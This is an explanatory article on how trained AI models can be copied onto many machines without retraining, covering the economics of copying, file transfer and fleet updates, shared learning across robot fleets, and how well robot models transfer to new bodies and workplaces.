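# Why AI systems could be mass-produced already trained, and how fast that would let them spread

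## What does a new AI system have from the start that a new worker must learn?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does skilled work consists of hardware and a trained model, which is a computer file. The hardware includes chips and, for a robot or a driverless car, a body with motors and sensors. Factories have to build the hardware unit by unit, but developers produce the file once, at great expense, and can then put an identical copy in every machine. People can't copy skills this way, so each new electrician or surgeon starts from roughly the same place as the last one and spends years reaching the same level. A machine that leaves the factory already trained skips those years, so AI could in principle spread through an occupation faster than any training program could fill it with people. How much faster depends on what else has to happen before the machine can work.

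### How a model gets its skills

Training is how software acquires skills from data and practice. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the output is useless. The developer's computers feed in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, or a camera image paired with a record of how a driver steered. They measure how far the output is from the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. In another kind of training, the model tries out actions, often in a simulator, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. When training ends, the developer saves the weights, which now hold the skill, as a file.

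Running the finished model to do work is called inference. A computer loads the weights, takes in a question or a sensor reading, and calculates an output, normally without changing the weights. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. A thousand copies can run from the same file at once, each with its own task and its own record of that task so far. If one copy finds out where a warehouse keeps its spare parts, it can use that fact during its session. But the fact does not enter the weights, and other copies do not get it unless someone passes it on or trains the model again. A new machine therefore starts with everything the model learned in training but no information about the particular building where it will work.

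People can copy an AI system's weights without understanding them. Turing (1950) expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Human skill is often just as opaque, but it can't be copied as a file. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on psychological research to describe expertise as a stock of mental representations that people build through practice with good feedback. One of his cases is a firefighting lieutenant who ordered a crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant could not say why, and at first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. A later interview identified the cues: the room was too hot, the fire was too quiet, and water had too little effect on it. A colleague could not acquire the same instinct by hearing this story,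 and would need the experience of attending many fires.

### Adding a person and adding a machine

In the United States, an electrician needs a high school diploma and then usually a four- or five-year apprenticeship, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each year typically includes 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training plus some technical instruction, so the on-the-job training totals 8,000 to 10,000 hours. Most states then require a test and a license. A physician needs a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school, and three to seven years of internship and residency, according to the Department of Labor. If the bachelor's degree takes four years, the total is 11 to 15 years after high school.

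Much of this effort goes into replacing workers who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians' jobs to rise from 821,000 in 2025 to 896,900 in 2035, or about 7,600 a year, but it also expects about 72,700 openings a year. Roughly nine in ten of those openings come from people who retire or change occupation, and the trade has to teach their skills to someone else. When an AI system's hardware wears out, its owner has to buy a new machine, but that machine can run the same trained model.

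Adding a machine takes four steps:

1. **Building.** A factory makes the body and the chips. For purely digital work there is no body, and the step comes down to finding free chips in a data center.
2. **Installing.** Someone loads the weights onto the machine, a matter of copying a file.
3. **Local set-up.** Technicians calibrate sensors, supply maps or floor plans, connect the machine to other equipment and give it access to the records it needs.
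4. **Approval.** The customer, an insurer or a public authority agrees that the machine may work there.

People also go through versions of the last two steps. A newly hired electrician has to learn the site and hold a license. But a new machine doesn't need the long period of learning that comes before them, because the developer has already paid for its training.

### What the first copy costs, and the next

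Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once per model version however many machines use it. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more copy, is almost entirely hardware, electricity and set-up. If training costs F and each machine costs m, the average cost per machine for n machines is F/n + m.

As an invented example, suppose training an AI system costs $1 billion and each machine to run it costs $50,000. With 1,000 machines in service, the average cost is $1,050,000 each. With a million, it is $51,000, of which only $1,000 is for training. Now suppose it costs $200,000 to train a person for the same work. That cost barely falls as more people are trained, because although some costs are fixed, such as writing a textbook, every student needs teachers' hours and years of their own time. With these figures, machines become the cheaper way to add capacity at a little under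 6,700 units, before counting wages or running costs.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computation, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. A company can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on educating one person. A few dozen of these chips are still expensive, so the marginal cost of another instance is small only compared with the cost of training.

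Epoch goes further and claims increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. It makes two assumptions about compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform. First, doubling the inference compute for a given model runs twice as many copies and doubles the output. Second, developers can trade training against inference: if they cut training compute by a factor of x, they can keep output level by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Together, the assumptions make output proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. If c = 1, doubling both quadruples the output, because there is twice as much compute to run copies on and the better-trained model produces twice as much with each unit of that compute.

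Epoch concedes that the trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude, and that the simple version ignores the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output might cause. The assumption of linear scaling also suits software better than robots, since a delivery firm that doubles its chips without buying more vans will not deliver twice as many parcels.

### A workforce and a fleet compared

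Suppose an employer can expand by adding either college graduates or machines. A college admits 1,000 extra trainees to a four-year course every January, while a factory makes 1,000 machines a year to run a model that is already trained. Suppose also that nobody drops out, no machine breaks down, and each machine is set up and approved in the year it is made.

| End of year | Extra trained workers | Extra working machines |
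|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The first machines go to work during year 1 and the first extra people at the end of year 4. After that, the two columns grow at the same pace, and the gap stays at 3,000. Skipping the training gives the fleet a head start but doesn't change how many machines are added each year, which depends on what the factory can make. If the factory made only 200 machines a year, the fleet would number 800 when the first 1,000 trainees graduated.

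The difference also matters when the employer wants to speed up. If the college doubles its intake at the start of year 5, the extra students don't graduate until the end of year 8. The factory's owner needs a second production line, more parts and more chips, which may also take years, but training adds no further delay. If no suitable model exists at the start, all the machine dates slip by the length of the training run, but later batches don't need another one.

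After year 4, teaching places, instructors and willing applicants limit how many people can be trained. Apprentices learn beside qualified workers, so if every electrician trained one apprentice at a time, for four years each, the trade could at most double every four years. Actual growth is much slower, officially projected at 9 percent over a decade, because employers want only so many electricians. Demand would also limit the growth of a fleet of machines.

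### Where the argument comes from

The idea of educating a machine is older than the idea of copying a trained one. Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it, which he assumed would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He wanted to save labor, because he estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write the adult version by hand. His discussion of learning machines does not consider what could follow once one machine had been educated, although he expected the necessary knowledge to fit in perhaps a billion binary digits of storage, which people can duplicate. It would therefore be a stretch to read his proposal as an early case for mass production.

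*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) concludes that a different kind of machine, the upload, could be mass-produced already trained. An upload is a hypothetical software model of a particular person's brain, so it starts with the education that person has already had. Copies would be "immediately ready to become productive members of society", and their population could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, provided someone paid. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to new copies for as long as each one can earn an acceptable living. Copies of that one lawyer could end up filling a large part of the profession, at wages close to the lowest that any such upload would accept.

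Hanson is also quite cautious in the same essay, though later summaries tend to leave this out. He points out that every job is somewhat different and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, so a labor market needs time to absorb even fully trained newcomers. In a profession where no upload had experience, someone would first have to pay for the learning. He compares this to software, where a seller charges well above marginal cost to recover a large initial investment.

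In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Bostrom wrote that once the first AI system exists, each additional copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. He added that concentrating the computing power in one very capable system might be more efficient, in which case cheap copying would not produce a large population.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) compared copying a digital mind with raising a person. A person typically needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and by the estimate he used, raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind requires only access to hardware. He also suggested that minds might share individual skills as self-contained modules, to the extent that skills can be separated that way. By 2020, in *Sharing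 the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom were using "mass-produced digital minds" as a starting point for moral questions.

### Free copies and fast growth

Readers of this literature often confuse the claim that an extra copy needs no further training with the claim that the number of working machines can therefore grow fast. Bostrom moves directly from the first claim to the second: "Artificial minds could therefore quickly come to exist in great numbers". His proviso about hardware comes just before this sentence, and quotations can easily leave it out.

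A copy needs no further training, almost by definition, because an identical file on identical hardware has identical skills. This applies only to tasks the model could already do, in the kind of machine and surroundings its training prepared it for. A forecast of rapid growth in the number of working machines can fail even when copying works perfectly, as it does in the example of the factory that makes 200 machines a year.

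The early authors saw the need for hardware more clearly than any other condition. Sotala writes that the size of a digital population depends mainly on the amount of hardware available, and Hanson says growth depends on factories and the money to pay them.

It is less clear whether a trained model's skills would transfer to new settings. An uploaded human mind in a humanlike body would bring a general ability to cope with new places, which a trained model may lack. If developers have to retrain the model for every new type of robot arm or every new city, they incur part of the fixed cost again each time and can spread it over fewer machines.

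Approval rules could speed up or slow down the spread of AI systems. States license electricians one at a time because each person's skill has to be checked separately. With identical copies, a regulator could test one version of a model and approve every machine that runs it, which would make approval another fixed cost. But if the regulator required a new decision for each city or site, approval would slow every expansion, however cheap the copies were. Hanson expected the main limits on copying to be "economic and political", and asked who would pay for the copies and who would try to stop them.

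## How is trained software installed and updated across many machines?

Copying a file of weights onto a new machine takes seconds or minutes over a good connection. Fitting the model to the machine's chip beforehand takes more work, as does calibrating and testing the machine afterwards.

### From the training cluster to a working machine

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits for each weight. A robot's computer has far less memory than a training cluster and reads it more slowly, so the developer usually compresses the model before installing it. In a process called quantization, each weight is rounded to one of a smaller set of values so it takes fewer bits. Seven billion weights occupy 14 GB at 16 bits each, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

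Compression can also make the model faster, because much of the running time is spent moving weights from memory to the chip. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 robot foundation models, which are large models that can control machines across many tasks. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Software that combines 4-bit weights with fewer, larger calculation steps ran two of the 18 models 2.6 to 2.9 times faster than standard optimized software did. No equivalent existed for the other 16.

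Data centers use compressed models too. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, comes in a 4-bit version, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that writes software for running large models. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 1.4 TB, compared with 5.6 TB for 16-bit weights. Rounding weights changes a model's outputs slightly, so the developer has to test the compressed version that every machine will run.

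At the factory, a technician or an automated station writes the file to the machine's storage and checks that the copy is exact. The check compares the copy's checksum, a short number computed from every bit of the file, with the developer's.

Calibration takes longer because two robots of the same design are never quite alike. If a camera is tilted one degree off, an object a meter away appears about 1.7 cm from its true position. The robot photographs a printed pattern of known size, and software uses the image to calculate the camera's angle and position and how its lens bends light. The arm also moves to reference positions while software records the error in each joint sensor. Each robot stores its corrections in its own small file, so all the robots can use the same weights.

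Calibration may not remove every difference between machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of up to 96 robots of one design, found that extra training on a single robot could make a model worse at hard tasks on other robots. The paper suggests that the model may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

The last step is an acceptance test, in which the machine performs a set of standard tasks. If it picks up a test part 50 times without a miss, its true failure rate is probably below about 6 percent. This test will catch a badly mounted camera but not a rare mistake in the model. To find rare mistakes, the developer has to test the model for much longer, but only once per version.

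### How long the copying takes

The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with seven billion weights at one byte each is 7 GB, or 56 billion bits, and takes 56 seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. A model with a trillion weights of the same size is 1 TB, which takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

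Data centers can beat these figures because many machines send and receive different parts of the file at once. Moonshot AI reports on PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page that it can update its trillion-weight model, Kimi K2, across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes moving the same model from the machines that train it to the machines that run it in 7.2 seconds, down from 53. At one byte per weight, the faster transfer moves more than a terabit per second.

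### On board or in a data center

A machine can run a model on its own computer, or send its sensor readings to a server and wait for commands. The largest models have to run in data centers because they are too big for a robot's computer. A trillion weights need 500 GB even at 4 bits each, while NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a powerful computer for robots, has 128 GB of memory. Running in a data center suits a chatbot because its user can wait a second for an answer. It also makes updates simple, since the operator replaces the file on its own servers and every user gets the new version.

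Smaller models can run in either place. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates response times for π0, a robot foundation model with 2.7 billion weights. It treats ten responses a second, or 100 milliseconds each, as acceptable. The calculations assume ideal software, and one real system reached 73 to 83 percent of the calculated speed.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Time per response |
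|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 53 ms |
| Nearby server (B100 chip) | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| Nearby server (B100 chip) | 5G | 28 ms |
| Nearby server (B100 chip) | 4G | 73 ms |
| Distant data center (B100 chip) | 4G and a slow long-distance link | 273 ms |

Running the model on a server works better than running it on the robot, unless the connection is poor. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites evidence that running the model on board can shorten a robot's battery life by up to 45 percent, and notes that one server can handle several robots. Splitting the model between robot and server rarely helps, because the robot then has to download large intermediate results. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this download alone takes 44 ms over WiFi 7.

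One reason to run the software on board is that the connection can slow down or fail. A car on a freeway at 30 meters per second covers about 8 meters in 273 ms, and if the link drops, it gets no commands. A machine that can't safely stop and wait therefore needs its essential skills on board. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model for this purpose, based on the company's small Gemma models. The company offers it for robots that have to work without network delay or an internet connection (Google DeepMind, 2026). Xu and colleagues also cite privacy, since some owners can't let camera images leave the building.

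A model that runs on board a robot needs a suitable design as well as a small file. Xu and colleagues tested whether 18 models could each supply 20 actions a second, the rate used in a common simulated test. One model, MolmoAct2, can generate actions in two ways, so there were 19 set-ups, and only 10 of them kept up on the Jetson. A single call took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds, and the number of weights explained only 9 percent of the variation. The slowest model generated its actions one small piece at a time. Faster ones produced a batch of up to 50 actions per call, which the robot could carry out while the model generated the next batch. With a long batch, however, the robot reacts later when something moves.

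The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* worked at tables and took their commands from the cloud. The cloud usually took 200 to 250 ms to return a batch of actions, which was fast enough for packing boxes. During one day with 96 robots, the developers logged 30 breakdowns, 19 of which began with a computing or network fault. A car at speed can't simply stop when such a fault occurs, as a tabletop robot can.

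### Updating machines already in use

An over-the-air update sends new software over a network to machines that are already in use. Typically, the machine downloads the file in the background, checks it, and restarts with the new version when idle.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, updated its fleet's software in June 2026 after several cars had driven into construction zones on freeways. Waymo described the update in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The law treats such a correction as a recall, but no car had to go to a dealer. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began the update on June 16, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driving without a human had it, an average of about 300 a day.

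Copying the software probably took up little of those 13 days. The filing doesn't give the file's size or say where the cars received it, but if each car had needed 7 GB, one 10-gigabit line could have served the whole fleet in about six hours. Finding and fixing the problem took longer than distributing the fix. Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, four weeks before the update began, and started lifting the restriction in stages on June 25.

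An earlier update went out at a similar pace. After some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, the company decided on October 30, 2025 to send out a software correction ahead of its normal schedule. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo tested the new software and then installed it on 3,067 vehicles in stages between November 5 and 17.

Simpler changes can be much faster. NHTSA (2026) reports that 3,791 Waymo vehicles had new maps and tighter weather limits by April 20, 2026, after a car drove into floodwater. These changes restricted where and when the cars could drive while a proper remedy was still in development. Fox Business, in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, dates the floodwater incident to the same day, April 20.

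New Waymo cars also get the latest release, so a car built in 2022 and one built this year can run the same version. People who already know a trade each have to learn anything new individually. Suppose a change in wiring methods required every electrician to take a 40-hour course. For the 821,000 electrician jobs in the United States, that would come to nearly 33 million hours, or more than 16,000 years of full-time work. Developers of a robot electrician would have to train one new version and send it out. Some older robots might still miss the new skill, because an update can't add memory or a sensor, and a skill may not carry over to a different body.

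### Sharing weight changes

Copies might also learn new skills from one another, not just from the developer. The best-known argument for how much this could matter comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he calls a model on digital computers "immortal" because they are built to run the same model identically on different hardware. A brain, or a low-power analog computer that exploits the quirks of its own parts, is "mortal" because what it has learned dies with it. Hinton introduced mortal computation in a 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a way to train neural networks that might suit such analog hardware.

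A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only if another one learns to imitate its outputs, and Hinton compares this to education, "a slow and painful process". Identical digital copies have a shortcut. Thousands of them can each study different data and then average the changes that they would make to their weights:

w ← w − η · (1/N) · Σgᵢ

- **w** is the list of weights, which is the same in every copy at the start.
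- **N** is the number of copies.
- **gᵢ** is the gradient from copy i. For each weight, it gives how fast the error on that copy's data would rise if the weight increased.
- **Σ** means adding up the gradients of all N copies, and multiplying by 1/N turns the sum into an average.
- **η** is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.
- The arrow means that the result replaces the old w in every copy.

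Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose one weight is 0.50, η is 0.1, and three copies compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The average is 0.1, so all three copies change the weight to 0.49. If each copy has processed the same amount of data, the result is the same as if one copy had processed all of it. The method works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. Two people can't average their synapses because the synapses in one brain don't match those in the other in this way.

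In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton said that this makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". The published abstract gives no calculation for that figure, but developers already use the mechanism to train large models. Thousands of chips in one data center process different data and average their gradients at every step.

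Sharing gradients is harder when the robots are spread across a country, because each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. For a model of seven billion weights at one byte each, every robot would have to send 7 GB per step. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, sending the gradients for 10,000 steps would take six and a half days. Robots could share less often, but the weights of copies that learn separately for long enough diverge, and a model made by averaging them may work worse than any one of the copies.

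### What fleets do now

Developers usually collect records of what the machines did, train a new version centrally and send it back to all of them. *SOP* (2026) describes a fast version of this cycle, using 10 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. After every attempt, each robot uploaded a recording that included any corrections by a human supervisor. A central computer trained continuously on these recordings, and the robots downloaded new weights within seconds or tens of seconds, switching versions only between attempts. After three hours, success rates were 94 to 98 percent. In a smaller test on restocking alone, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80 percent success and four robots took 72. The paper calls this scaling near-linear, although four times as many robots learned only 2.4 times as fast.

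*Learning from Fleet Experience* applied the approach to 96 robots and removed most of the human teaching. The developers first trained π0 on human demonstrations and corrections for each of five tasks. The robots then practiced on their own, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table. When a robot failed, software took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. Training then gave extra weight to what the successful robots had done in those moments.

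Only one of the five tasks involved all 96 robots, which packed a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and closed it. The training run produced 9,834 attempts in less than eight hours. This practice raised the success rate on that task from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Across all five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent. The final average was 16.7 points higher than the average for people operating the robots by remote control, though most people would presumably do better with their own hands.

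Fleet size made a large difference. With 16 robots, the success rate at packing phones reached only 86.7 percent, and with eight it fell below its starting level. But each robot practiced for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment can't show whether eight robots would have caught up with more days of practice. Without the search for similar moments, the 16-robot success rate dropped to 64.2 percent. People still had to judge and reset nearly 10,000 attempts, and each model learned a single task on one type of robot.

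### Bandwidth, privacy and forgetting

Recordings are smaller than a long series of gradients, but uploading them from a whole fleet still takes a lot of bandwidth. One attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 GB, and the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, or roughly 5 gigabits per second. The site had a dedicated 30-gigabit link. At the same rate per robot, 10,000 robots would need more than 500 gigabits per second, so a large fleet would have to select or compress what it uploads.

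Privacy may be a firmer limit, because a household robot records video inside someone's home. If owners or the law don't let the recordings leave the robot, a central computer can't train on them. Sharing weight changes instead would avoid sending the video, but it would use the bandwidth described above, and an outsider can sometimes reconstruct parts of the data from the changes.

New training can also damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on five real robot-arm tasks, one after another. After the fifth task, the model averaged 31.4 points out of 100 across all five, while models trained separately for each task averaged 86.9. It scored zero on the second task, on which a dedicated model scored 97.5.

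The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the average rose to 97.2, and keeping 2 percent of the recordings was enough to prevent nearly all the forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports that large pretrained models sometimes forget nothing when trained with a small store of old examples. Zhu and colleagues warn that forgetting is worse on real robots than simulated tests suggest.

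A model trained on a new task with very few examples of its old ones may also confuse its tasks. *Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction for an earlier task could trigger a competing task the model had learned later. A developer who adds one skill therefore has to retest the old ones before sending the new version to the fleet.

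## Does software trained on some machines work in other bodies and places?

An exact copy of a model can perform worse on a new machine than on the ones its developer used for training. The weights map sensor readings to movements, and this mapping works only while the new machine and its surroundings resemble those in the training data. Small differences matter because most jobs require many steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. The robot then completes the task 82 percent of the time. If a slightly different gripper lowers the success rate per step to 97 percent, the completion rate falls to 54 percent.

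### Two robots of the same design

Even after calibration, robots from one production line differ slightly, for example in joint friction and fingertip wear. Suppose one arm stops 3 millimeters short of where the model directed it. The next camera image differs slightly from anything in the training data, which makes the next command a little worse. These errors can build up until the robot drops the part it is holding.

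Developers deal with these differences by varying the conditions during training. In a simulator, they can randomly change the friction, lighting, object weights and camera position between attempts, a method called domain randomization. The model then can't rely on any one value and has to use what the cameras show. A robot that takes a new image several times a second can also correct a 3-millimeter error as it moves.

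Real fleets supply this variety without a simulator. The phone-packing model in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded almost every time on two robots that had supplied none of its training data. Software copied to another machine of the same design can therefore keep nearly all of its skill, provided the training data came from many units.

### Robots with different bodies

Software is harder to transfer to a robot of a different design, because the same command has a different effect. Many models output an angle for each joint. On an arm with two 30 cm links, raising the upper link 30 degrees and bending the elbow a further 60 degrees puts the hand 52 cm from the shoulder. On an arm with 45 cm links, the same angles put the hand 78 cm away, which is 26 cm too far.

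An engineer can account for differences in arm geometry by having the model output a hand position and using conventional software to calculate each arm's joint angles. But that software won't determine that a large arm should grip a shirt from above, or how one arm can do a job meant for two. *π0.7* (2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compared hand positions with joint angles as outputs in the company's earlier models and found no clear advantage for hand positions. Finding a suitable way to do the task seems to matter more than converting coordinates.

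The main remedy is to train one model on many robot bodies, or "embodiments". If the data include several kinds of robot setting a table, the model can learn what stays the same, such as where the fork goes, separately from the movements that depend on the arm. The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023), led by Google DeepMind, pooled about a million recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions, according to the website Live in the Future. On five robots whose labs had little data, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the method each lab had developed for its own robot. Where a lab had plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on that lab's data alone, and only a much larger model did better.

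Larger models also brought in knowledge from outside robotics. Lee (2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google started with a language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. Physical Intelligence combined this approach with data from multiple robots in π0, which it trained on material from the internet, the Open X-Embodiment data and its own recordings from eight robots.

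π0.7, a successor from April 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on transfer between bodies. The developers tested whether it could perform a task on a robot for which nobody had recorded that task. They often used the UR5e, an industrial arm that is much longer and heavier than the lightweight arms behind most of the company's data.

| Task | Robots that supplied the data | Robot in the test | Result |
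|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack; nesting containers | UR5e, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did far better than the earlier models |
| Folding a shirt | Small, two arms | UR5e, two arms | π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time |

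The robots' movements differed from the original ones. People operating the small robot held the grocery bag open with one arm and filled it with the other, but the single UR5e arm was tall enough to drop the shirts in by itself. To fold a shirt, operators tilted the small robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 kept the larger robot's gripper vertical. A second model helped by generating pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with a grasp that suited the larger robot. π0.7 then had to produce movements that would make the scene match the picture.

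For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced remote operators to fold a shirt with the UR5e for the first time. They averaged 375 hours of experience across all robots, and each had three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, almost the same as the model. But with 30 attempts, chance alone could move an 80 percent success rate by about 14 points either way, so the operators may have been noticeably better or worse than the model. They would probably have improved with a day's practice.

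The operators' score doesn't show how much skill the model lost by changing robots, but the paper's overall results give a better idea. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Training on data from the same robot doing the same task may therefore raise the success rate by about 10 to 30 percentage points, although the tasks in the two groups differ. The training data also included the UR5e doing other jobs, so the robot wasn't new to the model.

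Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports transfer to robots absent from the training data. The start-up's model, Dream-1, can control many robots with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, including an 18-year-old research robot. The company chose which video clips to publish, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it works. An earlier model from the same team needed 30 minutes of data from a new arm before it could attempt unfamiliar tasks with it. The company says this used to take hundreds or even thousands of hours.

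Google DeepMind has used a single model to control entire humanoids. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that the July release could do this but that its dexterity still lagged. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes the November successor as the company's most capable model of this kind, with improved dexterity and reliability. Balance depends on the length and weight of a robot's limbs, so walking is likely to be harder to transfer between designs than picking up a cup.

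### Sharing perception between machines

Perception should transfer between bodies more easily than movement, because a box is two meters away whatever kind of arm reaches for it. In December 2026 Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory presented FAR-1, a model with 62 billion weights that specializes in understanding physical scenes. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), which draws on the laboratory's own announcement and technical report, reports that FAR-1 can recognize objects, estimate distances and predict how a scene will change. A robot might otherwise need several models for these tasks. FAR-1 uses only some of its weights for each input, to save computing, and can give a short response to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds.

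In Amazon's tests, FAR-1 scored 58.1 at finding and outlining objects from a written description, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialist model from Meta. Amazon also reports that FAR-1 outperforms the models that several existing robot systems are based on. These scores measure how well FAR-1 interprets a scene, not how well a robot using it can handle objects.

Amazon wants to use FAR-1 as a common base for systems that move around and handle objects. The same weights could then process visual input for many kinds of machine, and each kind would be trained further in how to move. That could save Amazon a lot of repeated work, since it had deployed its millionth robot by June 2025, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025).

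### New rooms and new tasks

A model can also fail on a familiar robot because the room or the job is new. If every recording of a dirty table shows a robot putting dishes in a tub and trash in a bin, a model trained on those recordings may do the same whatever the instruction. π0.7 was much better than its predecessors at following the reversed instruction, to put the dishes in the bin and the trash in the tub. To move food from the microwave back to the fridge, it needed the generated pictures.

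They also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up and wiping away spills, and it again followed them far more reliably than the earlier models did.

Variety in the training data seems to account for much of this. When the developers removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less damage. According to the paper, though, it is hard to be sure which tasks are truly new to a model with so much training data, because some recordings may show related skills that nobody set out to collect.

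π0.7 still needed a person to teach it longer jobs. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when asked to, because the job has several stages, but it could when a person talked it through them with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used these instructions to train a second model to do the prompting. The robot performed about as well without the person, and nobody had to record new arm movements.

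The article *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes GEN-1.5, a robot model from Generalist. A person using a pair of hand-held grippers demonstrates a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's weights. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. A demonstration this short can't teach a robot how to grasp, only which task to do.

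Even a model made for other purposes can sometimes control a robot with a little practice. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five iterations, the model produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Most of the local work goes into making a robot reliable enough for a business to use all day. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how other companies adapt its models. The companies record demonstrations, train a version of the model on them, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. After Almond repeated this cycle for four days, its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of small parts that go into the robot itself. Four days is much shorter than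 an apprenticeship, but the robot learned only one task, and an electrician has to learn hundreds.

Adapted models still need some human help. A Physical Intelligence customer whose robots pack orders reported better success rates with each new generation of the model, but had a remote team to step in when a robot got stuck.

### Knowledge that exists in one workplace

A robot that can handle every item in a warehouse still won't know that the left-hand elevator jams in wet weather, or that one customer wants fragile goods packed on top. Developers can't include such facts in the training data if nobody has written them down, and many are true of only one building. Office work also depends on facts people learn on the job, such as which figures a manager will check first or why a strange piece of old code has to stay.

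A copy can easily get some of this knowledge by reading a floor plan, a manual or another copy's notes. Judgment that comes from practice, like the firefighting lieutenant's, is harder to write down.

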